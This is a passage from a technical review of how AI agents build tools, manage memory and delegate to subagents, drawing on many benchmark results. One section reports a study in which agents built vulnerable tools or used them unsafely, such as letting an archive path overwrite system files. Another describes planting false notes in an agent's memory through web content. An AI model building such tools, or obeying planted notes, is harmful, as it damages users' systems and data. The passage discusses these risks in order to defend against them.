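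The restricted agent's score of 55.5% was also 7.2 points below the official result for the same model, so an agent can evidently do better without self-made tools. This suggests that much of the drop came from forcing a terminal-based agent to make its changes through the screen. To isolate the value of tools, a test would have to let the agent edit the task's own files and keep notes, but not save programs.

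### Skills for a later session

A tool kept for later tasks has to work for an agent that doesn't remember making it. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 87 tasks, from flood analysis to software repair. In one session, an agent studied a task and wrote skills for it, but was told not to solve it. A fresh session then attempted the task with only those skills. The same models also attempted the tasks under two other conditions, once with no skills and once with curated skills, which experts had chosen or written.

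| Harness and model | No skills | Self-written skills | Curated skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

Li and colleagues probably found larger gains from curated skills than an ordinary user would see, because they picked skills from the top quarter by quality and rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. That selection doesn't explain why agents did worse with skills they wrote themselves than with no skills.

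Li and colleagues looked for the reasons in a small set of runs, chosen because the results differed sharply between conditions. In 10 of the 12 audited Codex and Gemini CLI runs, the agent never opened or mentioned the self-written skills. In a Claude Code run, the agent spent the whole attempt writing the skill. It produced a correct 3D file along the way but left it in a temporary folder because it had been told not to solve the task.

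Some skills were used and spread an assumption. One skill's instructions gave the units of a 3D scan as millimetres and included a script to convert them. In two later attempts, the agent ran the script without checking and submitted a mass that was wrong by a factor of about a thousand under the test's rules. The benchmark's maintainers later changed the test to accept the millimetre reading as well, so the case is weak evidence of an error, but it shows how readily an agent in a later session can rely on a skill's instructions.

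The audit leaves part of the result unexplained. A skill that the agent never opens can't mislead it, and in Codex and Gemini CLI the agent wrote the skills before the scored attempts began, so writing them didn't take time from those attempts. Yet these two harnesses had the largest drops in score. The runs in the audit may not be typical, or some other difference between the conditions may have lowered the scores.

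Self-written skills did less harm in an earlier release of the benchmark. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that across that release's 86 tasks, agents with self-written skills scored 1.3 points lower than agents with no skills, while agents with curated skills scored 16.2 points higher. The releases can't be compared directly because the benchmark's tasks and some of their instructions changed between them, according to *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026). Self-written skills didn't help on average in either release, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

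The studies' very different conditions may explain why these results seem to conflict with the gains in Live-SWE-agent. In Live-SWE-agent, the model builds a tool partway through a problem, once the difficulties are apparent. It uses the tool in the same session, so it can test it immediately and change it. In SkillsBench, the model writes a skill before making a full attempt, and a different session has to find the skill and choose to rely on it. Together, the two studies suggest that it is better to build temporary tools during the work and save only those that have proved useful.

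### Growing libraries

Agents that save every tool soon have a large library with many overlapping entries. Luo and colleagues used eight models to compare several ways of building libraries for algebra, table and date problems. The table shows changes in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to models writing code with no library.

| Method | Algebra: tools, change | Tables: tools, change | Dates: tools, change |
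|---|---|---|---|
| CREATOR | 405, +2.3 | 470, +2.6 | 180, −10.6 |
| CRAFT | 138, −3.2 | 180, −5.1 | 25, −4.9 |
| REGAL | 8, −2.8 | 7, −2.7 | 9, +1.7 |
| GATE | 45, +10.7 | 43, +8.7 | 11, +8.3 |

CREATOR made one tool for every test problem and never reused one. REGAL had the smallest libraries, but Luo and colleagues found that many of its tools did little more than wrap a basic operation, so a small library doesn't guarantee useful tools. In this comparison, the method of Cai and colleagues reduced accuracy by 43.8 points on the table problems. It had worked well on puzzles that all follow one pattern, but a single general tool probably suits varied problems less well.

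In GATE, a method that Luo and colleagues propose, one model solves tasks and requests tools, and another looks for suitable ones and builds any that are missing. The second model also checks each new tool for bugs, generality and handling of unusual inputs. If the tool's code closely resembles that of existing tools, the model merges them into a more general one. A new tool enters the tool library only if the agent used it in a correct solution.

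GATE also deletes tools used fewer than (L_max/L) × log₁₀(N) times, where N is the number of tasks so far, L is the tool's layer, and L_max is the number of layers in the library. A tool's layer is one above the highest layer among the tools it calls. With 200 tasks and four layers, the minimum is five uses for a second-layer tool and three for a top-layer tool. After 2,000 tasks, the minimums are seven and four. Complex tools have a lower minimum because an agent needs them less often. GATE never deletes a tool if another tool it keeps depends on it.

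This rule counts how often a tool is used but not how much work each use saves. It would keep a trivial shortcut that the agent uses constantly, and it could delete a tool that was used only twice but saved an hour of work each time. Multiplying the number of uses by the estimated saving per use would bring the rule closer to the break-even test.

The controls seem to help. On the date problems, one mid-sized model scored 88.7% with the full method. Its score fell to 71.1% without the review of new tools, 72.4% without merging and 78.9% without deletion. Reviewing and merging add work to building each tool, so part of GATE's better result comes from doing more checking and maintenance at the start.

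Each new tool can also make the existing ones less useful, because a larger library makes the right tool harder to find. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested curated skills on 84 SkillsBench tasks. Agents performed best when they had to load all the curated skills and worse when they could choose whether to load them. Their performance dropped further when the researchers mixed in irrelevant skills, even though there were only five skills in total.

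Even a good skill can make an agent perform worse. In SkillsBench, curated skills lowered the average score on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some led the agent to follow an elaborate procedure when a simple one would have worked, and others replaced a better method the model would have used on its own. Li and colleagues propose that every skill state its expected overhead, the cases it is meant for and a simpler fallback. A model that writes its own skills could record the same details to help it decide in later sessions whether to use each skill.

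### Untested and unsafe tools

A few successful runs are weak evidence that a tool is reliable. Cai and colleagues run three tests on each tool, but a tool that fails on one input in five would pass three independent tests about half the time. If a test fails, the model may correct how the test calls the tool, but not the tool's own code. They use the tests mainly to produce examples of how to call the tool.

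Security faults are even less likely to appear in ordinary use. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) uses 25 pairs of tasks, with each pair targeting a different type of vulnerability. The first task is harmless and gives the agent a reason to make a tool, such as one that unpacks an archive into a folder. The second is similar but potentially dangerous. For example, the archive might contain a file whose path points outside the folder, so a careless tool would overwrite part of the system.

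Across eight models, the agent behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks, as judged by another model. The rate ranged from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. All eight models are now old, and the tasks were designed to expose faults, so the figures don't estimate how often today's agents make unsafe tools in normal work. The agent also never did the second task without a saved tool, so it isn't clear how much of the risk came from reuse.

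In 34.5% of cases on average, the tool itself was vulnerable. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, usually by leaving out a check. One agent made a tool that removes names, phone numbers and similar details from customer records. The agent later used it on medical records, where the tool left in ages and postcodes that could help identify patients.

Testing that tool more thoroughly on customer records wouldn't have prevented the mistake. An agent that takes a tool into a new setting needs to check it again there. These repeated checks reduce the net gain from each use, and a tool that needs a careful check every time may never save enough work to justify building it.

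Shao and colleagues suggest scanning each new tool's code for known weaknesses before saving it, then having a second model reassess the tool whenever the agent reuses it in a new context. They tested neither measure, but they did test a simple safety instruction for agents that turn public software projects into tools. The researchers hid malicious code in 371 samples, and Qwen3-235B, the most cautious of six models, refused only 7.3% of them. When told to assess the project's safety first, it refused 69%.

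Tools that act directly on files and settings also need a way to undo mistakes. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that CUAWright's agents could make irreversible changes and leave sandboxing and automatic rollback to future work. They ran their experiments in controlled environments, where a damaged file affected only the test.

### Keeping tools correct

A saved tool can fail when the format or meaning of the data it reads changes, a common problem called data drift. For example, if a database starts reporting delays in minutes instead of seconds, an old tool may keep running but return wrong answers. An agent that writes new code each time may notice the new unit, but it may also make a new mistake on any run.

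Amazon's warehouse system shows how a saved tool can make such problems easier to find. Each of its tools has a version number, and the agent writes new code only when the tools can't handle a step. In production, the tools cut the median response time by 42%. On 1,500 past alarms, they cut the error rate by up to 53%, mainly because the agent handled the same step the same way in every run.

Amazon's team also found that versioned tools made the system easier to audit. If the agent writes new code for every alarm, a reviewer has to find and read the code from that run to understand a decision. With versioned tools, the reviewer can read one program and know how it handled every alarm that used it. When the results change but the version hasn't, the cause is probably in the data. The team found drift in its data sources this way, as well as gaps in the written procedure that improvised code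 could have hidden.

These benefits depend on work that nobody does on most agents' tools. An agent that saves nine scripts during a desktop task has no labelled cases or reviewers, and it won't use the scripts thousands of times. Giving each script the same treatment as Amazon's tools would take far more work than the script could save. Deleting the scripts when the task ends avoids the work of maintaining them. If one keeps proving useful, the agent can save it with a version number, a few test cases and a note of the input data it needs.

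## When agents save to memory, and when they delete

An agent reads a wrong note in its memory and acts on it without the crash or error message that a broken tool often produces. The accuracy of the memory therefore depends on how the agent, or the harness around it, decides what to save, correct and remove.

### Five operations and three kinds of control

An agent can write, update and delete memory entries, merge ones that overlap, and retrieve ones for the current task. Retrieval doesn't change the store, but several deletion rules rely on a log of which entries the agent has retrieved. According to *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval* (2026), current systems mostly judge an entry's future value by how recent, frequently used or important it seems.

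*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes three ways of governing these operations:

- **Fixed rules.** In a system called MemoryBank, each memory loses strength over time according to a set formula. Such rules are cheap and predictable, but they stay the same even when they lead to bad results.
- **The model's own deliberation.** In Mem0, a language model decides case by case whether to add, update or delete an entry. This can take account of what an entry means, but it uses extra model calls and depends on how well the model follows its prompt.
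- **A learned policy.** Some systems, such as AgeMem, train the model's memory decisions on the results of later tasks.

Many harnesses, including Claude Code, combine fixed rules with the model's deliberation.

### Anthropic's instruction as a decision rule

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* includes a short memory instruction that developers can give to the company's Fable 5 model. It relies on the model's deliberation, and it amounts to four questions:

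1. Is this a lesson from the work? If so, save it in its own file, with a one-line summary at the top and the reason it mattered. Approaches that proved right count as well as corrections.
2. Does the code repository or the chat history already record it? If so, don't save it.
3. Does an existing note cover it? If so, update that note.
4. Has a note turned out to be wrong? If so, delete it.

In the login example, the agent wouldn't save the corrected order of the credential steps, because the code now shows it. It would save that the tests need a local Redis database, unless the project's instructions already mention it.

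Recording the reason behind a lesson helps a later session judge whether the lesson still applies. Leaving out what the repository records avoids a second copy that could go out of date when the code changes. A short pointer may still be worth saving for facts that take thousands of tokens to find in the repository. The chat history is a less reliable record than the repository, because Claude Code eventually deletes old transcripts.

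The instruction doesn't require the agent to consider how likely the lesson is to come up again, so a correction qualifies for saving even if it will never be needed again. Under it, the agent also deletes only notes it has found to be wrong, so an accurate note that nobody uses stays, and an outdated one may stay until it causes a mistake.

A saved procedure can become harmful even if it is still accurate. Anthropic warns in the same guide that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and can make its output worse, so a change of model is a good time to review the whole store.

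### One remark that became a file

On 3 July, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) described how Claude Code saved one of his instructions as a file in the project's memory folder. He had told it to use its judgement, for all coding tasks, to choose a suitable lower-power model and run it in a subagent. He was following a tip for making his Fable tokens last through the few days before a price rise.

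The file quotes Willison's sentence with the date and a session identifier. The model then added a reason, that coding rarely needs the most capable model, and a procedure for dividing the work. Sonnet, a mid-range model, should do substantial coding, and the smaller Haiku should make trivial edits. The main model should review the results before committing them, and should itself handle design, auditing and other work that needs judgement.

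Willison clearly authorised the delegation, but his prompt didn't ask for a saved file. "All coding tasks" can reasonably cover future sessions, and the agent read the phrase fairly narrowly by limiting the note to one project. The model itself came up with the division of work between Sonnet and Haiku. Willison had asked it to use judgement about which model to use, and the saved note partly settles that choice for later sessions.

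The note has no end date or condition for review. It gives cost as a general reason and leaves out the price rise, so an agent reading it in a later session can't tell that a temporary situation prompted the request. Delegation might be even more worthwhile at the higher price, but the choice of models could still go out of date. By October, Willison was writing about a new version of Haiku, which might handle work that the note assigns to Sonnet. A line asking for a review after prices or models change would take only a few tokens.

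Some mistakes in the note would be easy to miss. The main model's review might catch bad code from a cheaper model, but if the agent kept starting subagents for edits it could make faster itself, the only sign would be extra token use. Willison reported that he was getting a lot done and that his Fable allowance was shrinking more slowly. That suggests the note was working, although he didn't compare the total cost or the quality of the code. He also knew the file existed, whereas a user who doesn't look in the memory folder would need the agent to mention what it had saved and how long it would apply.

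### Experiments on saving

Agents that save everything can do worse than agents that save nothing. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested this with one agent that answered questions about medical records, one that planned short driving routes and one that identified network attacks. Each began with 100 or 180 stored examples and worked through 1,200 to 2,392 tasks, retrieving the most similar past cases for each one. Most runs used GPT-4o mini, a small model that is now old.

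| What the agent adds to memory | Medical records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that pass a strict check | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The strict check simulated a careful human reviewer by comparing each result with the known answer. An agent in normal use rarely has such answers, so its results are likely to be closer to those in the third row. Coding agents can check their results more easily than most, because they can often run tests.

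Cao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Remember Me, Refine Me*, found a similar pattern when they added one control at a time. A small model, Qwen3-8B, completed 40.3% of 150 tool-calling tasks without memory. Saving lessons from every run raised this to 40.8%, while saving them only from successful runs raised it to 44.3%. Also letting the agent retry failed tasks, and save the lesson if the retry worked, brought it to 45.0%. Deleting unhelpful entries added only 0.2 points to the completion rate, but it raised the share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts from 64.7% to 68.0%.

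An unmanaged memory can make an agent perform worse than having no memory. In a newer experiment, *AdMem* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 707 tasks, including household simulations, online shopping and text adventures. The agent solved 388 tasks without memory and 312 with Agent Workflow Memory, which turns the agent's own successful runs into procedures and never removes any.

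With AdMem, the researchers' own system, the agent solved 441 tasks. The agent predicts the result of each action before taking it. A second model then compares the prediction with the actual result and writes a note. The note's score rises when later actions that use it succeed and falls when they fail. AdMem eventually removes notes that the agent seldom retrieves.

Deletion probably explains little of that gain. AdMem can't remove a note until the agent has made 500 further retrievals, and it also gives the agent planning tools. Of 20 text adventures, the agent solved 8 without memory. With AdMem's long-term memory but no planning tools, it solved 4 on the first pass and 6 on the third pass through the same games. The full system solved 9 on the first pass and 12 on the third. According to Wang and colleagues, the extra work also makes each step take up to about twice as long and use up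 to about three times as many model calls.

### Experiments on deletion

Xiong and colleagues also tested two deletion rules. One periodically removes records that the agent has rarely retrieved. For the medical agent, this meant any record with no retrievals in the last 200 tasks. The other removes records that the agent has retrieved about five or more times if the tasks they were retrieved for had poor results on average. The table shows accuracy and the number of records left at the end.

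| Records removed | Medical, strict check | Network, strict check | Network, model's check |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.9%, 1,012 | 63.3%, 860 | 60.7%, 1,083 |
| Rarely retrieved | 39.0%, 302 | 61.8%, 148 | 59.6%, 163 |
| Poor results | 42.7%, 784 | 67.7%, 755 | 53.1%, 1,115 |
| Both rules together | 42.9%, 248 | 63.5%, 82 | 53.8%, 160 |

Removing rarely retrieved records shrank the memory by more than two-thirds in these cases and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points, so it is a reasonable way to save space, at least when tasks are similar. Removing records with poor results improved accuracy when the check was strict. When a model did the checking, removing them made the network agent 7.6 points less accurate, because a model that misjudges results also deletes good records. A developer without a reliable test of success should be cautious about deleting records based on their results.

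### How a stored error spreads

Xiong and colleagues found that when a new task closely resembles one stored in an agent's memory, the agent's output tends to resemble the stored output too. If the stored output is wrong, the agent is likely to repeat the mistake. If it then saves the new result, its memory will contain two wrong examples that it may retrieve for later tasks.

To measure this, they reran the driving tasks with the same retrieved cases but replaced the agent's stored routes with correct ones. The gap between the original and corrected runs grew as the work went on when the agent saved everything or relied on a model's check, but gradually closed with the strict check.

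An error in one memory can also spread to memories built on it. Suppose an agent saves a note wrongly saying that the login tests need Redis. It then writes a summary that lists Redis as a requirement, and later a deployment skill that installs it. Deleting the note leaves the summary and the skill in place. *PACMI* (2026) includes a benchmark of 100 cases in which new evidence undermines one memory that supports a second, which a third then uses. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* recommends linking each derived entry to its source, so that the agent can find every entry it needs to recheck.

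### Harm from repeated rewriting

Updating and merging memories can introduce errors even when the original information is correct. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 could solve every time without memory. The model wrote lessons from the correct solutions and revised them after each puzzle. After ten rounds, its accuracy on the same puzzles had fallen to about 53%. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions in one pass, accuracy stayed at 100%.

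The information was the same in both cases, so the repeated rewriting must have caused the damage. Zhang and colleagues found that models group unrelated problems together, omit the conditions under which a lesson applies, or base a rule too closely on a few examples. Each revision then builds on the errors in the previous one.

More capable models don't avoid the problem. In another test, a coding agent had full control over its memory and could inspect, revise or delete anything:

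| Model | No memory | Best score | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Measuring the later fall from the best of many scores exaggerates it, because the best score is partly luck. Comparing scores with and without memory avoids this problem, and only Claude Sonnet 5 still scored higher with memory at the end.

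Agents that could choose whether to condense their records mostly kept them raw, and they were twice as accurate as agents that had to condense every time. This is a good reason to rewrite notes only occasionally and to keep the evidence behind each lesson. Anthropic's rule of one lesson per file should also help, because revising one note then leaves the others untouched.

### Recognising an outdated fact

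Before an agent can update a note, it has to recognise that new information replaces something it has stored. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested this on 468 real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. A memory that kept every version returned an outdated one first for 53% of questions.

Sorting the two closest matches by date put the current fact first 92.5% of the time. But the model still read the old version, which can lead to wrong answers. In one comparison, two memory systems returned the same first entry for every question, but one also returned old versions. When the entries had no dates, the two models that read them answered correctly less often with the old versions present, by 29.5 and 65.6 percentage points.

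Replacing the old version avoids this, if the memory can match the two statements. When all the statements used full names, matching on the exact name put the current fact first for 97.2% of questions and halved the size of the store. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the figure fell to 16.9%. A method that matched partial names reached 71.4%. Because matching can fail, marking an old version as no longer valid is safer than overwriting it. The agent can then undo a mistaken merge.

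An agent may find new information and still rely on the memory it makes outdated. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 400 everyday scenarios in which later evidence made an earlier memory invalid. The best model answered 55.2% of the questions correctly. Models often accepted an outdated assumption when the user's question contained it, and they struggled to recognize that one change should affect related memories.

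### RefCon's deletion rule

*RefCon* (Prathama, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory system that deletes a memory if the agent has retrieved it at least 15 times and it contributed to a successful task no more than half of those times. The 15-retrieval minimum is for agents that make three attempts at each task. Cao and colleagues used the same rule with a minimum of five retrievals.

Here is how the rule would treat four invented notes from the login project:

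| Note | Retrievals (f) | Successes (u) | u/f | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start Redis before running the tests | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | Keep |
| Use the old deployment command | 16 | 5 | 0.31 | Delete |
| Never restore a backup over the live database | 15 | 1 | 0.07 | Delete |
| Renew the security certificate in January | 2 | 0 | 0 | Keep |

The rule is right about the deployment command but wrong about the backup warning. The agent retrieves the warning for every database task because the wording is similar, but needs it only when restoring a backup. Suppose the warning's one success prevented a $5,000 loss, an average of $333 saved per retrieval. The rule gives that success the same weight as one in which the Redis note saves about 2,000 tokens.

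The certificate note stays because the agent has retrieved it only twice. This protects rare knowledge, but the rule also never deletes notes that the agent hardly ever retrieves. A rule that deleted rarely retrieved notes instead would remove the certificate note well before January.

The result also depends on what counts as a contribution. A rule that credits a memory with every success that follows its retrieval can delete helpful notes and keep harmful ones. It would probably delete a note that raises success on a hard kind of task from 30% to 45%, and keep one that lowers success on easy tasks from 90% to 70%. Comparing runs with and without each note would avoid both mistakes, but it takes extra runs.

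Chance can also cause a deletion. A memory whose true rate of association with success is 60% has a 21% chance of seven or fewer successes in its first 15 retrievals, which would be enough to delete it. With a minimum of five retrievals, the chance of deletion is 32%. RefCon is also designed for agents that have no access to correct answers, so the same misjudgements that harmed the network agent may distort its success counts.

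Archiving a memory instead of deleting it would make these mistakes reversible. A developer can also exempt warnings about rare, serious harm from the rule. For the live database, a permission rule that blocks the restore would be safer still, because it works even if the agent doesn't retrieve the warning.

### Why source and date matter

Some false entries begin as mistakes, but someone can also plant one deliberately. Agents read web pages, files and messages that other people write, and can copy text from them into memory. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk in AdMem, which they didn't test against attacks. AdMem gives every new note the highest possible score so that the agent will try it, which also gives false notes priority before there is any evidence for them.

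Each memory entry should record its source and date. A user's instruction, a test result and a claim on a web page deserve different amounts of trust, and an agent can't tell them apart if the note contains only the conclusion. The agent should treat a claim from outside as information to check, not an instruction to follow, until a test or a person has confirmed it. The date shows which of two conflicting notes is newer and when a fact is old enough to need checking.

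Recording these details takes few tokens. If a source and date add 20 tokens to a note that loads in every session, they use 10,000 tokens over 500 sessions. An outdated note was estimated earlier to cause 10,000 tokens of misdirected work, so the details save as many tokens as they use if they prevent one such mistake in those 500 sessions.

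## When agents start subagents

An incorrect note in memory can do harm for months, but most subagents finish within a single task, so their benefits have to outweigh their overhead within that task. Whether they do depends largely on how well the work divides into separate parts. Models vary widely in how often they delegate, and those that delegate the most don't reliably benefit the most.

### What a subagent provides

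Subagents can work at the same time, so independent jobs finish sooner. OpenAI's *Subagents*, part of the Codex documentation as of May 2026, suggests using them first for work that mainly involves reading, such as exploring code, running tests and summarising. Codex could also split a document of several million tokens among subagents and combine their findings.

When a subagent keeps its searches, logs and false starts in its own context window and returns a summary, the main window holds mostly requirements, decisions and results. In a long session, this material can otherwise bury the useful information in the main window, a problem OpenAI calls context pollution. The model's performance also falls as less relevant text builds up, which OpenAI calls context rot.

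A subagent can also check work without having seen how the main agent arrived at it. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) recommends that users who want an unbiased review ask for a subagent that doesn't see the earlier discussion.

Finally, several subagents can attempt the same problem. This helps only with mistakes that vary between attempts. Suppose one attempt fails 30% of the time, and half of those failures come from a misunderstanding common to all attempts. The failure rate can't fall below 15%, however many attempts the orchestrator runs. If a single agent can reduce its failure rate to 10% by thinking longer, that is a better use of the tokens. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) derives the general form of this comparison.

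### What a subagent costs

A new subagent starts with only its brief and its starting instructions, so it often repeats searches the main agent has already done. Giving it more information at the start would reduce the repetition but use more tokens. Anthropic handles this tradeoff differently for different subagents. Claude Code's built-in Explore subagent, which searches code, starts without the project's instruction files or a summary of recent changes. This keeps it fast and inexpensive, but it may lack a project rule that the main agent is following.

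Subagents can also interfere with each other. In OpenAI's service for running teams of agents, the main agent and all its subagents share one set of files, so agents that edit the same file have to coordinate. Even when subagents only read, the main agent has to reconcile results that overlap or disagree.

GitHub found most of these problems in Copilot CLI, its command-line coding agent, by using language models to analyse full session records. The main agent sometimes started a subagent for a narrow task that its own brief already described completely. The subagent then searched the repository again, sometimes with outdated or incorrect file paths, while the main agent waited.

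Giving a subagent a separate context can reduce the amount of text that agents process, but repeated work can cancel the saving. *When to Use Subagents* (Yuan, Wu et al., 2026) proves that splitting a task at the right point never increases the total context processed if the full sequence of steps is known in advance. Suppose a task has 20 steps, each adding one unit of text. A single agent processes 0 earlier units at the first step, 1 at the second, and so on up to 19 at the last, for a total of 190. If two agents take ten steps each, and the second needs one unit from the first at each step, the total is 45 + 45 + 10 = 100.

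In practice, the second agent may need extra steps to orient itself. Six such steps raise the total to 181, and a seventh raises it to 198, which is more than the single agent needed. The proof also omits the discount that providers give on resent text, which further reduces the money saved.

### How readily models delegate

Anthropic has repeatedly advised developers on models that delegate too much. Its current general guide, *Prompting best practices*, says Claude Opus 4.6 has a strong tendency to use subagents and may start one to explore code when a direct text search would be sufficient and faster. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says this later model delegates more readily than its predecessors, which multiplies cost and time on small tasks.

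Anthropic reports the same tendency in Fable 5 but advises developers to use subagents frequently with that model, because it is much more dependable at starting parallel subagents and keeping them on course. The general guide lists delegation among the behaviours that differ between Fable 5.2 and earlier models, and leaves the details to a separate guide. The general guide also says that Claude's latest models delegate appropriately without explicit instruction, although the warning about Opus 4.6 comes immediately after.

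By contrast, OpenAI's May 2026 documentation said that Codex doesn't start subagents automatically and should use them only when the user explicitly asks. OpenAI's newer *Using GPT-6* says that the company trained GPT-6 Astra to divide work among parallel subagents, but that the model may delegate less often than developers want. OpenAI therefore offers an instruction that encourages delegation, whereas Anthropic's instruction for Opus 5 discourages it. OpenAI's advice is based on behaviour observed in Astra, so developers using other GPT-6 models need to test it on their own work.

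Products built on these models have their own defaults for delegation. A developer using OpenAI's multi-agent service has to switch it on. By contrast, OpenAI describes ChatGPT's "ultra" setting as working through a team of agents, and Anthropic's *Working with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Cowork* describes an office assistant that splits a big job into parts and gives each part to a subagent.

*APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting work, measured how often eight models start subagents in the same harness:

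| Model | Runs with subagents | Average subagents per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 4.9 |
| GLM-5.2, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.5 | 69–89% | 2.3–3.2 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code, Muse Spark 1.1 | 37–40% | 1.1–1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B | 12–13% | 0.2–0.4 |

Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 delegated most, but their scores differed by less than one point from those in another harness. Grok 4.5, which delegated in 69% of its runs, was the only model with a statistically reliable gain. *APEX-Accounting* attributes heavy delegation to the models' preferences because it wasn't associated with better results. But comparing two harnesses can't isolate the effect of subagents, so some of the delegation may have helped while another difference between the harnesses lowered scores.

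A model that delegates often in one setting may not delegate at all in another. In *Singularity-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each had to build software that serves a language model to paying users. Both could start subagents through their usual coding harnesses, Claude Code and Codex, but neither did. GPT-6.1 Sol repeatedly noted that it should use none unless explicitly asked, which is almost exactly the rule in Codex's May documentation.

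That restraint may come from the harness's instructions as much as from the model's judgement. Claude Code similarly adds its own delegation instruction for Opus 5, but only when developers use its standard system prompt. Counts of subagents therefore apply to a model in a particular harness and may change when either does.

### Which tasks gain

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), the largest controlled comparison of single agents and teams, found that teams can nearly double performance on one kind of task and severely reduce it on another. The study tested 260 combinations of task, model and team design. It gave single agents and teams the same tools, instructions and maximum total number of steps, so a team couldn't do better just by doing more work.

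They tried four designs. An orchestrator directed the others in the centralised design, while agents exchanged messages as equals in the decentralised one. A hybrid combined the two. In the independent design, agents never communicated, and their outputs were simply joined together. The table shows how far the average team score was above or below the single agent's, as a percentage of the single agent's score:

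| Task | Worst team design | Best team design |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | −35% | +9% |
| Common office tasks | −11% | +6% |
| Terminal tasks | −19% | +2% |
| Repairing software | −15% | −2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −70% | −39% |

The centralised design most resembles an orchestrator with subagents. It raised the score on financial analysis from 34.9% to 63.1% and made almost no difference to web research and office tasks. It lowered the score on Minecraft planning from 56.8% to 28.2%.

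The records of these runs show why. A single agent assessing a merger searched the news, then company filings, then other sources, and ran out of steps before covering enough of them. A team could investigate several sources at once. In Minecraft, a single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a wall, move six blocks into place and craft it. The team assigned one agent to the recipe and another to checking the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between them used up steps that the team needed for the task.

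A shared limit on steps compares designs fairly, but it penalises teams more than everyday use does, because a user can often let a team use more tokens than a single agent would. The coding results are also uncertain. Each combination covered only 20 tasks from each of the two coding benchmarks, so one task changes a score by five percentage points. The models, which include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old.

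Anthropic reported that subagents raised Opus 4.6's score by 2.8 percentage points on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Kim and colleagues' best team of agents gained 2.9 points on a related benchmark. Web research seems to benefit modestly when agents can follow separate leads, but the team's design matters, since teams whose agents never communicated scored 35% lower than a single agent.

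#### How connected the steps are

Yuan and colleagues propose a way to predict which tasks will divide well. They represent each step of a task as a point and draw a line between two points if the later step would go noticeably worse without the earlier one. A bridge is a line whose removal would split the diagram in two. A subagent can take over the steps on one side of a bridge because the two sides share only one piece of information.

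In the login example, the question about session timeouts had such a bridge, since the main agent needed only the subagent's 420-token answer. The repair had no obvious one, because the agent had to consider the source files, the existing tests and the effect of its own edits together.

Yuan and colleagues compared a single agent with three existing multi-agent methods and with their own, SAIGE, which starts a subagent only where it predicts a bridge. All of them ran on the Codex harness. These are the scores with DeepSeek V4 Pro:

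| Task | Single agent | Three existing methods | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal tasks | 76.7 | 67.5–71.5 | 75.5 |
| Writing a whole code repository | 48.7 | 41.0–47.4 | 49.2 |
| In-depth research | 51.5 | 48.4–54.4 | 55.2 |
| Everyday tasks | 53.6 | 52.7–65.9 | 71.8 |

The pattern was the same with GPT-5.6 Luna. SAIGE raised its score on everyday tasks from 62.3 to 74.4 but lowered it on terminal tasks from 77.1 to 75.1. Coding tasks had fewer bridges than research and everyday tasks. On both kinds of coding task, SAIGE did about as well as the single agent, mainly by avoiding the drops in score seen with the other methods, so these results give little reason to delegate coding tasks to subagents.

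Finding the bridges is still hard because an agent has to predict them before doing the work. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, SAIGE's predictions on everyday tasks scored 0.66 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision (the share of predicted bridges that were real) and recall (the share of real bridges it found). Performance was more closely related to precision. An agent that misses a bridge does work it could have shared, but splitting a task at a false bridge can leave a subagent waiting for information that never arrives. A needless subagent may therefore do more harm than a missed one on tasks like these.

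The structure of a task seems to be a better guide to whether adding agents will help than any fixed threshold for single-agent performance. In the earlier study, Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tends to lower performance once a single agent succeeds more than 45% of the time. A high score does leave less room for improvement, but in these results the single agents on everyday tasks scored 53.6 and 62.3, and both gained more than 12 points from SAIGE.

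#### Long tasks

There are theoretical arguments both for and against using subagents. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* describes Tran and Kiela's argument that a single agent makes better use of a fixed number of reasoning tokens than agents that pass summaries to each other. Their reasoning is that a summary can lose information from the original but can't add any, a principle called the data processing inequality. They tested three families of models on questions that require linking several facts, and the results supported their argument.

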